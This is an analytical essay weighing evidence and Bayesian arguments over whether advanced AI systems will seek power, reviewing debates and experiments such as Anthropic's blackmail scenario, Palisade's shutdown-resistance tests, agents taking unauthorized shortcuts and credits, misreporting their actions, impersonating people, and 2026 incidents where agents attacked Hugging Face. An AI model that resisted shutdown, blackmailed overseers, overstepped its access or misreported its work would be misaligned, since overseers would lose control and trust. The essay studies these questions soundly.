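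A successful prediction earns little credit if everyone else would have made it too. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum cross-post of Barnett and colleagues' essay objects to praising Yudkowsky for foreseeing that AI systems would exploit flaws in their rewards. Researchers had already published an example in 1998. They trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, but it learned to ride in circles because they rewarded it for moving towards the goal without penalizing it for moving away. If people on both sides expect such failures, another one has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

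The charge of explaining things afterwards is fairest against Yudkowsky and Soares. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, one of the book's online supplements, they write that training a young AI to act a certain way has little bearing on whether it pursues strange things once it matures. If so, the behaviour of today's systems, good or bad, is hardly evidence for or against their theory. Other people who worry about AI have made predictions that can be tested sooner. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, for instance, predicted in 2022 that systems with certain goals would behave well only while they expected supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. Researchers can look for that pattern in systems far weaker than a superintelligence.

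### Before and after

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, another supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, explains why they expect so little from tests of weak systems. It divides the development of AI at the point where a system, or a group of systems, could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers can learn from their mistakes before that point, but afterward their methods have to work the first time. Crossing that point also changes the thing developers want to test, because a weak system sees no realistic chance to take over and a strong one does.

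Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the limits of testing AI systems with the example of a coworker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town to see if he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick a weak AI system into believing that it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system that falls for the trick differs from one clever enough to see through it, and that being told you have a weapon differs from building one yourself and understanding it in detail.

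S.K. applies the same reasoning to everyday use. No known model could keep running without humans, so a model that destroyed them would gain nothing. If a system would behave well today whatever its goals were, each harmless conversation has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a million of them provide no evidence about what those goals are.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between being powerless and being able to take over the world, because many agents are in between. Nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, for example, yet it could not wipe out humanity. They argue that AI systems will pass through this middle range too, and that people can observe and correct problems while they do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare slowly improving AI to dragons, which will roast their keepers once they mature, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues reasonably reply that nobody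 knows anything about raising dragons.

How much the middle range helps depends on whether a system that would seize great power would also seek small amounts of it. A dishonest cashier who pockets coins in the first week will lose the job before getting the key to the safe, while a patient thief will leave the coins alone. Training might produce AI systems of both kinds. The impatient ones would give developers a warning and a chance to study the problem. It is hard to know whether the lessons would also work on patient systems, because a patient system would look much like a trustworthy one.

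Both sides use analogies to argue about whether results from weak systems carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Newtonian mechanics made excellent predictions but would fail for cargo sent to distant planets at close to the speed of light. The discussion in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia too. These examples show only that methods sometimes carry over to new conditions and sometimes don't. It would help more to say exactly what changes for an AI system. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* says that developers will train systems on tasks that are easy to grade, in situations where the systems can't cause a disaster, and that the systems will later become much more intelligent and have many more options. The post finds the argument from this change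 much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares claim. Still, researchers can test part of it now by checking how well behaviour learned on easily graded tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to grade.

Another commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay rejects the demand for evidence, arguing that many arguments about AI risk are necessarily logical rather than empirical. But these arguments aren't purely logical, because they depend on assumptions about what training produces. The commenter has a better point that when researchers demonstrate worrying behaviour, sceptics dismiss the setting as a toy or say the researchers induced it. Anyone who asks for evidence should be willing to say beforehand what kind of experiment would be good enough.

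### When seeing nothing is evidence

Finding no evidence for a theory counts against it only as far as the theory made such evidence likely. Suppose your prior is 20 percent that advanced AI systems will seek power. You also think there is a 2 percent chance of seeing present systems attempt power grabs even if the theory is false, perhaps because a model imitates science fiction. Now suppose that researchers look and find none. (This is an imaginary result, since real experiments have been less tidy.) Your new credence should be

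0.2 × P(none | true) / [0.2 × P(none | true) + 0.8 × 0.98].

If the theory implies a 20 percent chance of early signs, P(none | true) is 0.8, and finding none lowers your credence only to 17 percent. If it implies a 90 percent chance, P(none | true) is 0.1, and your credence falls to 2.5 percent. If researchers do find a power grab, the same formula gives your new credence when you replace the probabilities of seeing no signs with the probabilities of seeing them.

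| Chance of early signs if the theory is true | Credence if researchers see none | Credence if they see some |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 17% | 71% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 92% |

Present systems can neither refute nor support a theory that makes early signs no more likely than they would be if the theory were false. Someone who thinks early signs have a 20 percent chance of appearing if AI systems will later seek power can treat their absence as slight reassurance and their presence as a serious warning. These responses are consistent because, with these numbers, the chance of seeing any signs is less than 6 percent, so a small fall in credence is far more likely than a large rise.

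The large rise also depends on how often such behaviour would occur if the theory were false. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it's unclear how far the warning signs in current systems come from role-play. If role-play and similar causes had a 15 percent chance of producing an apparent power grab, seeing one should raise credence in the theory from 20 percent to only 25. An ordinary, human-sounding explanation can therefore weaken the evidence, as Barnett and colleagues want it to.

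So both sides have to state their probabilities before they see the evidence. A believer who gives early signs a 90 percent probability and, after a year without any, claims to have given them 20 percent is doing what Barnett and colleagues complain of. It is no better for a sceptic to call a power grab very unlikely and then, when one happens, say that any model trained on science fiction would have done it.

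Yudkowsky and Soares add in the same supplement that a system that recognizes a test might stop showing worrying behaviour where overseers can see it, while the underlying tendency remains. Suppose you divide your 20 percent equally between two versions of the theory. On the open version, early signs have a 90 percent chance of appearing. On the patient version, they have a 2 percent chance, the same as if the theory were false. If you then see nothing, the open version falls to about 1 percent and the patient version rises slightly to 11, for a total of about 12 percent. More years without signs will hardly lower that total, because almost all of it is now on the patient version, which makes such years just as likely as they would be if the theory were false.

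Barnett and colleagues would presumably say that the patient version never deserved a 10 percent prior, any more than the poisoned cookies did. Watching systems behave well won't settle this disagreement about priors. Tests that a system cannot tell from real opportunities to seek power might help more, as might a reliable way of reading its goals from its internal workings.

### What sceptics owe for iteration

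One heading in Barnett and colleagues' essay reads "They present no evidence that we can't make AIs safe through iterative development". The claim that we *can* also needs evidence, and Barnett and colleagues offer two kinds. First, cars, planes and electricity all became safer as people used them, found faults and made improvements. Second, language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI released models, observed problems and patched them, without ever discovering a general solution to alignment. This is real evidence, and anyone who expected models to become harder to control with each generation has to explain it.

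The record of iteration covers only problems that people noticed and survived, and developers can't patch a flaw they haven't found. S.K. gives an example from *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which a company builds successive generations of AI. Its researchers miss the misalignment of one generation because they can't read the system's reasoning, and the next generation turns against them. The story describes one way iteration could fail, but it can't establish how likely that is. To be confident in iteration, sceptics need a reason to think that hidden flaws will be rare or that developers will find them in time.

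Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a real case, the loss of the submersible *Titan*. Its operator, the tourism company OceanGate, fitted it with sensors that were supposed to warn of hull damage. In 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations told managers that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds, and the company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. OceanGate made a few more deep dives without incident. On the dive of June 18, 2023, the *Titan* imploded, killing everyone on board.

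The people at OceanGate had a warning about the *Titan* but didn't know how to interpret it, and the successful dives that followed were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. But Yudkowsky and Soares chose a disaster as their example, and they acknowledge that modern military submarines rarely implode, partly because engineers learned from early ones that did. Iteration made submarines safer, even though it didn't save the people on the *Titan*. Barnett and colleagues can expect iteration to make AI safer only if its early failures are small enough to learn from.

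Barnett and colleagues also have a positive theory of training, which is that you do get what you train for. They compare gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, to learning within a lifetime, because it adjusts all of the network's parameters, whereas natural selection acts only on the genome. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. A commenter objects that developers choose a fairly simple measure of success and a rule for updating the network, not the individual parameters, and that the measure and the rule would easily fit into DNA. The theory can be tested, because it implies that systems trained to respect limits will mostly go on respecting them in unfamiliar situations.

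*AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a different case for patience. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that AI was boring or unimportant, as Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. A review in the law journal Jotwell illustrates the paper's three stages. Creating a new language model is invention, using it to build a better research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products. Slow diffusion would give people more time to discover what goes wrong, but it would give less protection against a system that escapes control inside the company that built it,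 before it becomes a product.

In their September 2025 companion, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. To their credit, they also criticize readers who moved towards their own view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5, since one product release shouldn't change anyone's mind about the course of AI. But a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* notes that by "normal" they don't mean mundane or predictable. If upheavals on the scale of electricity count as normal, and so do surprises, it is hard to say what would count as abnormal. Their most testable claim is probably about the speed of diffusion, which bears only indirectly on whether AI systems will seek power.

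Some criticism on both sides concerns motives. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is still popular mainly because people want it to be true. Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's methods are closer to theology than to science. Such remarks may explain why people hold a view, but they don't help establish whether it's correct.

Häggström described the underlying mistake in a 2017 blog post. The philosopher Karl Popper emphasized that a scientific theory must be falsifiable. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. Häggström uses the term "vulgopopperians" for people who claim a similar asymmetry in favor of whichever hypothesis they prefer. They put nearly the whole burden of proof on the competing hypothesis and take their own for granted until someone conclusively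 refutes it.

Häggström's example was a dispute about whether humans could build superintelligence by 2100. Two colleagues treated superintelligence like a black swan, assuming it was out of reach until somebody produced one. They dismissed opposing arguments as showing a "mere logical possibility". Häggström imagines an opponent who makes the reverse demand. This opponent argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some concrete obstacle, and that we should assume superintelligence is attainable until somebody exhibits that obstacle. Häggström finds both demands arbitrary and wants people to treat the two hypotheses symmetrically.

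Barnett and colleagues avoid the crude form of this mistake because they would accept evidence from weaker systems, but they come close to it when they fault their opponents for not proving that iteration will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares make the opposite demand. They want a method that we know will work on the first try. That may be a reasonable condition for building a superintelligence, but the lack of such a method doesn't show that alignment will fail.

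### Predictions to make in advance

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published two commentaries on the incident. The title of *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) presents it as the kind of failure to expect from any complex technology. *On the Loose* (2026) calls it an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", but notes that the agents did not copy their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of OpenAI's computers. Both descriptions may be true, but if nobody has said beforehand what each view predicts, people can fit almost any incident into the view they already hold.

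These observations would support the claim that advanced AI systems will seek power:

- Systems gather access, money or computing power that their task doesn't require, although nothing in their instructions suggests it.
- This behaviour becomes more common in more capable systems, even though developers train against it.
- A system covers its tracks or resists shutdown in real use. *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether a smarter version of OpenAI's agents would have done either.
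- Systems behave worse when they have good reason to think that nobody is watching.
- A system copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and tries to stay there.

Others would count against it:

- Systems leave real and apparently unwatched opportunities for power alone, even when power would help with their task.
- Serious misbehaviour becomes rarer from one generation to the next, including in tests that the systems don't recognize as tests.
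- A fix for one kind of misbehaviour also works in situations that the developers never trained for.
- Apparent power grabs disappear when researchers remove cues that invite a model to play a villain.
- Methods that reliably find goals planted by researchers find no hidden goals in ordinary models.

Each prediction also needs a date and a probability. Suppose a believer gives a 60 percent chance that some system will copy itself out and try to stay out within two years, and a sceptic gives it 5 percent. If it happens, the evidence favours the believer's view by a factor of 12; if it doesn't, it favours the sceptic's by about 2.4 (0.95 divided by 0.4).

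## Evidence of power-seeking in trained systems

In 2023 there was too little evidence to test predictions like these. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world. Simple programs had sought power in toy environments, and language models had written answers that expressed a willingness to gather resources or protect their goals. But a model may write such answers only because its training data contain similar ones, and writing them is very different from acting on them.

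The evidence of specification gaming, where a system exploits a flaw in its reward, was much better than the evidence of power-seeking. The programs with the Lego brick and the simulated bicycle both exploited such flaws, but the bicycle program gained no power over anyone by riding in circles.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote the review, concluded that the evidence from real systems was weaker than the conceptual arguments. She interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics. Several said experiments made up only a small or very small part of their reasons for concern. One weighted experiments at 40 percent and theory at 60, but admitted to "pulling this out of the air a little bit".

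Hadshar suggested that power-seeking might require more capable or more goal-directed systems than existed in 2023. Developers have since built agents that use computers and work through long tasks by themselves. If power-seeking does require such systems, signs of it should now be easier to find.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the best-known experiment. In 2025 its researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the role of an assistant at a fictional company and let it read the company's email. Some messages implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it, and others revealed that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*, the model threatened to expose the affair in about 84 percent of runs.

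Anthropic also tested 16 models in scenarios of this kind, under the name "agentic misalignment". In the most extreme one, an executive who meant to shut the model down was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. News Ghana reports that the models cancelled it about 60 percent of the time on average.

The emails didn't tell the model to blackmail anyone. It had to work out how it could use the affair to prevent the shutdown, which takes some of the strategic awareness that Carlsmith's argument requires. The 84 percent rate is much less informative because it depends on the scenario, which ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that Anthropic acknowledges this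 in its supplementary material.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not observed such blackmail in practice. This is only mildly reassuring, since few real assistants learn at the same time that they will be replaced and that someone has a secret they could use to prevent it. The more serious difficulty with the evidence is that an affair discovered just before a shutdown is an obvious plot device, and a model trained on many stories may simply have continued this one as its beginning suggested.

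### Resistance to shutdown

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, treats a simpler test by Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, as the most comprehensive so far. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

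When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when told to comply even if doing so interfered with its current task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. News Ghana reports that Grok 4 resisted in 97 percent of runs when the researchers moved an instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to carry more authority than a user's message.

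Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions confused them. The models had a task to finish and a warning that the next step would shut them down, and it was not obvious which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown would wipe the model so a more capable one could replace it.

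The second result is more interesting because a system that placed a high value on its own survival should resist harder on learning that shutdown means permanent replacement, and these models stopped resisting. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to choose between a deployed system and a possible replacement. Models that played the deployed system tended to favour themselves when the replacement was only slightly better, but many gave way as its advantage grew. Most models that played the replacement favoured themselves as soon as they had any advantage at all. The preference changed with the role researchers assigned, which also suggests something closer to a candidate's bias in its own favour than a fixed will to survive.

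Attributing the behaviour to confusion does not fully answer the original thesis, however. The thesis requires only that a system have something to finish, not that it fear death, and a model that keeps solving maths problems after a shutdown warning fits that description fairly well. Rajamanoharan and Nanda showed that a clear order to stop can outweigh the unfinished task, at least for those three models and that task.

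Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too. He denies that this gives much reason to expect resistance from a system whose actions would lead to existential catastrophe. Nobody would have come to harm in Palisade's test, which was a single study of a single task, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance. He thinks the results for the other twelve might even count against widespread resistance.

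These are good reasons for caution, but the first will apply to every experiment that anyone could responsibly run. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, similarly think that highly realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run. Researchers can still test the step that Thorstad doubts by varying the simulated harm and seeing whether models become more likely to stop as it grows.

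### Lessons from ape language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* takes its title from the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people thought she had invented a phrase. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, did with its trainers. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and that the trainers were cueing Nim without noticing.

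Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on AI scheming, which they define as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They say it relies on anecdotes and defines bad behaviour loosely. GPT-4 became famous for hiring a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretending to be blind, but a researcher had suggested the site and done the browsing for it. In a study of models that cheated at chess, researchers counted some merely unexpected moves as hacking, though o3 did hack, trying to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its games.

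The most useful criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* concerns control conditions. If researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and then let it learn that another is better, the model may waver between the two. The paper treats wavering between an order to finish some problems and an order to shut down as formally the same finding, with a frightening cover story. Without the harmless version for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the result is due to shutdown and how much to contradictory orders.

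That is a strong objection to claims about what a model wants, but a weaker one to claims about what a model does, because an operator who can't stop an agent has a problem whatever the reason. Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that training can give models a tendency to seek power that serves no goal at all, partly by teaching them to act out certain characters. Such a model might be very good at hacking but hopeless at strategy, so it could take dangerous actions as part of a plan that had no chance of working. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from systems that seek power rationally.

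Taylor illustrates his argument with scenarios, so it describes a possibility rather than a finding. But it shows that "the model was only playing a part" is less reassuring once the model has real tools. The older theory, which derives power-seeking from maximization, doesn't cover an agent that grabs power pointlessly, so anyone who relies on Taylor's mechanism needs separate evidence of how common it is.

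Summerfield and colleagues do not say that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. Uuk and colleagues were similarly cautious after rating 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole of that property, and produced results that would carry over to real use. They looked at eight properties that loss of control might involve, including self-preservation, strategic deception and the ability to replicate.

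Uuk and colleagues judged the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, while the two studies of replication had opposite results. None of the 19 scored highly on applicability to real use. Half of the review's six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

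### Tests that resemble ordinary work

Several researchers have responded to such criticism with less dramatic tests. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven tasks that a remote assistant might handle, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It can either scale services down and ask for more money or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

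The researchers ran ten models on every task under eight conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 percent), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each, though that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8 percent.

The comparisons between conditions tell us more than the average, because they bear on why the models took shortcuts:

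| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route works | 4 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route fails | 37 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, and it helps | about 17 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it doesn't help | about 1 |

(The last two figures are calculated from the percentage-point differences the paper reports.) Telling the model that success was critical made no difference. Models took the shortcut mostly when it was useful, and far more often when nothing else would work. These results are some of the best evidence so far that language models gain resources or access as a means to an end, as instrumental convergence predicts.

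These cases also involve a very mild kind of power. In about 18 of the 86, the rules allowed the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found a shortcut aimed at completing the task in 83 of the transcripts, and in 74 of those the model had tried the official route first. When that route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits and wrote that finance would sort it out afterwards, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Some models also misreported what they had done, including one that called an unauthorized transfer "finance-approved", but the researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

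Simple precautions helped too. In a follow-up, the Gemini models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4, as did giving them an approved way to report being stuck.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, reached a lower estimate. They had seven models administer a Linux computer for a total of 2,800 tasks. An AI judge flagged 51 cases of power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40. After correction, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers attributed part of Gemini's rate to hallucination, since the model would finish a task and start the next without waiting for instructions. When they instructed a model to seek power, the judge detected it in all 40 runs, so the low rates are probably not due to the judge missing cases.

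In half of the runs, the researchers threatened to terminate any model that passed too few tests. If models had a strong drive to survive, the threat alone should have increased power-seeking. The average rate of power-seeking found by the judge instead fell from 2 percent to 1 percent, though with so few cases the difference may be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did react to the threat, but in a way that is hard to object to. It went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier and said openly that it wanted to stay above the pass mark.

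However, Azarm and colleagues could hardly have described power-seeking as minimal if they had counted the models' refusals to abandon a task. During some tasks, they sent a security alert that told the model to abandon its work. Opus 4.6 rejected the alert 60 to 70 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 about 40 percent. Their definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight and resisting termination, but they counted these refusals separately, as resistance to a change of goal.

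The models had a defensible reason to refuse. The alert arrived as an ordinary user's message, and Opus 4.6 inferred that an attacker had stolen the code meant to authenticate it. Banks train their staff to be similarly suspicious. Developers who want agents to resist impostors will need to give them a way to recognize a real order to stop. Until then, observers won't be able to tell from some refusals whether a model is protecting its own power or its employer's computers.

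### Whether training makes it more common

Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems whose answers a program can check. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Palisade's researchers suggested that this training might partly explain resistance to shutdown, because it rewards a model for getting past obstacles. If they are right, models given more of this training should resist shutdown more often.

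Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested that prediction on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released many versions from different stages of training. They gave each version the same 76 prompts about matters such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour, and an AI judge decided whether each answer contained such reasoning. The share of answers that did was 25.0 percent after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2 percent after training on preferences between answers. It peaked at 46.1 percent early in reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8 percent by the end. In a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5 percent after the first stage to 22.4 percent at the end.

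The rate nearly doubled from the first stage to the peak, then fell to half its initial level by the last stage, so comparing only two stages could suggest either an increase or a decrease. This result contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning steadily makes models more power-seeking, at least for this family of models.

The result isn't firm enough to support the opposite conclusion. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 69 percent of the answers on average, but on only 55 percent at the peak, which is not much better than chance. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). If later versions reasoned at greater length, some of their answers may have ended before they reached the part the judge was looking for. The test also has the same weakness as the 2023 evidence, because it measures what a model writes about a scenario.

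Training may also teach models to seek reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late version of o3, both from a run without safety training. The researchers trained each version on synthetic documents. One set said that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set said the reverse. They then gave the models coding tasks that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

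The late version broke its promise in 87 percent of cases after learning from documents that graders reward finishing the task, and in 9 percent after learning that they reward honesty. The early version broke its promise much less often after either set of documents than it had before. So by late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about its graders.

This offers a rival explanation for much of the behaviour in other tests. A model that keeps working through a shutdown or tampers with a test may be doing whatever it expects to score well, rather than seeking power. That is partly good news for developers, because such a model will behave well if it expects graders to reward good behaviour. But it also fits the 2022 prediction about systems that behave well only under supervision. It is still unclear what such a model would do if it expected no grader.

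### Agents that acted outside their tests

Until 2026, sceptics could fairly say that nearly all the striking examples came from simulations. That year, agents affected real websites and companies in a series of incidents. The most serious was the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their cybersecurity skills had joined the attack. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

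If METR is right about the motive, the agents gained unauthorized access because it would help with their task. That would be power-seeking as a means, outside a simulation and with a real victim. But the purpose was narrow, and an agent trying to learn how a test works has no evident use for further power once it has learned this. Some of the agents may also have mistaken Hugging Face's systems for part of the exercise, in which case they misjudged the limits of the test and did not knowingly defy them.

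*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, *Scientific American*, August 7) describes another case, in which agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorized actions online during a safety evaluation by AISI. Moody (2026) adds in the technology blog Techdirt that some of the agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. In a third incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on their tasks together. Some impersonated one of the wiki's administrators.

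Moody objects to calling any of these agents "rogue", because the word treats software as a person and hides more important questions. He has a point, since the word implies a motive before anyone has investigated it. In the cases where the purpose is known, the agents were trying to complete or understand their assigned tasks. But they deceived people and used other people's systems to do it, and the argument for risk has always been about systems that do harm while pursuing another goal.

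The wiki incident also shows that the public record may be incomplete. It began by May, and Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months before disclosing it. Public counts of incidents therefore depend partly on how often companies choose to report them.

Counts from ordinary users have different problems. InfoCom's *Αυξημένα περιστατικά παραπλανητικής συμπεριφοράς από τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes an AISI-funded study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The researchers searched thousands of interactions shared on X and found nearly 700 cases in which chatbots or agents ignored instructions, got around safeguards or deceived someone. The number rose fivefold between October and March.

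An agent called Rathbun tried to shame its human controller in a blog post after being forbidden to take an action. For months, Grok made up internal messages and reference numbers to convince users that it was passing their suggestions on to its developers, which it could not do. Rathbun's post looks like an attempt to influence the person in charge, but Grok's messages may just reflect the usual tendency of language models to invent things. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who led the study, compares present models to untrustworthy junior employees.

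We can't turn 700 cases into a rate without knowing how many interactions went well. The fivefold rise in posts doesn't necessarily mean that the models had become worse, because more people probably used agents over those months and stories of misbehaving AI attract attention. The cases do show that this behaviour happens without a researcher's cover story to prompt it.

### Ordinary use and the developers' own ratings

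The best evidence against widespread power-seeking is how rarely it appears in everyday work. People now give agents a vast number of tasks, and there are few known serious incidents. The controlled tests gave similar results. In *Instrumental Choices*, models completed almost 99 percent of their tasks when the official route was open, nearly always by that route. Neither result would be possible if present models took every chance to gain power.

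Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) reports that METR also assessed agents using models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta between February and March 2026. METR found that the agents could not have hidden a large unauthorized deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change considerably within months unless alignment, security and monitoring improved.

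The assessment did find misbehavior. METR describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use certain software and then removed the evidence of how it had reached its result. An agent from Anthropic exploited a loophole after its programmer had told it not to cheat. According to METR, the companies were protected because the agents weren't capable enough to do worse. This is good evidence that agents could not have taken over in early 2026, but we can't infer much from it about what more capable agents would attempt. The attack on Hugging Face happened only a few months later.

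Developers publish their own risk ratings. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2026, rates the risk from misalignment as "low". Anthropic knows more about the model than anyone else, but it also profits from selling it and chose the standard for judging the risk. The physicists who reviewed the Brookhaven collider were in much the same position. A model may also pose little risk because it has good values, limited abilities or close monitoring, and only good values would count against the claim that more capable systems will seek power.

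### How far each finding reaches

The table sorts the evidence by three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that AI systems take actions their developers or users don't want. The next is that they seek power, including access, resources and continued operation, because it helps them do something else. The strongest is Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

| Evidence | Unwanted action | Power sought as a means | Power sought to a catastrophic degree | Rival explanation |
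|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail at a fictional company | Supports, in a simulation | Some support | None | The model continued a story that pointed towards blackmail |
| Working on after a shutdown warning | Supports | Some support | None | Unclear or conflicting instructions |
| Favouring itself over a replacement | Stated choices only | Weak support | None | The model argued for the role it had |
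| Shortcuts in office tasks | Supports, in about 5 percent of runs | Supports, on a small scale | None | Pressure to finish the task, with little regard for the rules |
| Linux administration | Supports, but rare | Weak support | None | Hallucination, or reasonable suspicion of a false alert |
| OLMo-3 at different stages of training | Written answers only | Mixed, since the rate rose and then fell | None | Unreliable judging and shortened answers |
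| Broken promises by o3 | Supports | Little bearing | None | The model aimed at reward and had no interest in power |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Supports, with a real victim | Supports, if METR is right about the motive | None | Agents may have misjudged the limits of the test |
| AISI's evaluation and the German wiki | Supports, on real websites | Some support | None | Agents pursued their tasks without regard to limits |
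| Nearly 700 reports from users | Supports, but gives no rate | Unclear in most cases | None | More use, more posts and ordinary errors |
| Uneventful everyday use | Counts against frequent misbehaviour | Counts against frequent power-seeking | Little bearing | Few tasks offer power worth having |
| METR's assessment of early 2026 | Some support | Some support | Counts against the ability, not the tendency | Later agents may be more capable |
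| Anthropic's "low" rating for Opus 5.5 | Counts against serious harm | Some evidence against | Some evidence against, for this model | The developer judged its own product |

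## When high stakes justify acting without proof

Nobody has observed an AI system seeking power to a catastrophic degree, and waiting for such an observation would be a poor safety policy. Advocates of precaution therefore argue that when the possible loss is enormous, people should act on less evidence than usual. The size of a loss doesn't make it more probable, so a person can support an expensive safeguard while expecting it to prove unnecessary.

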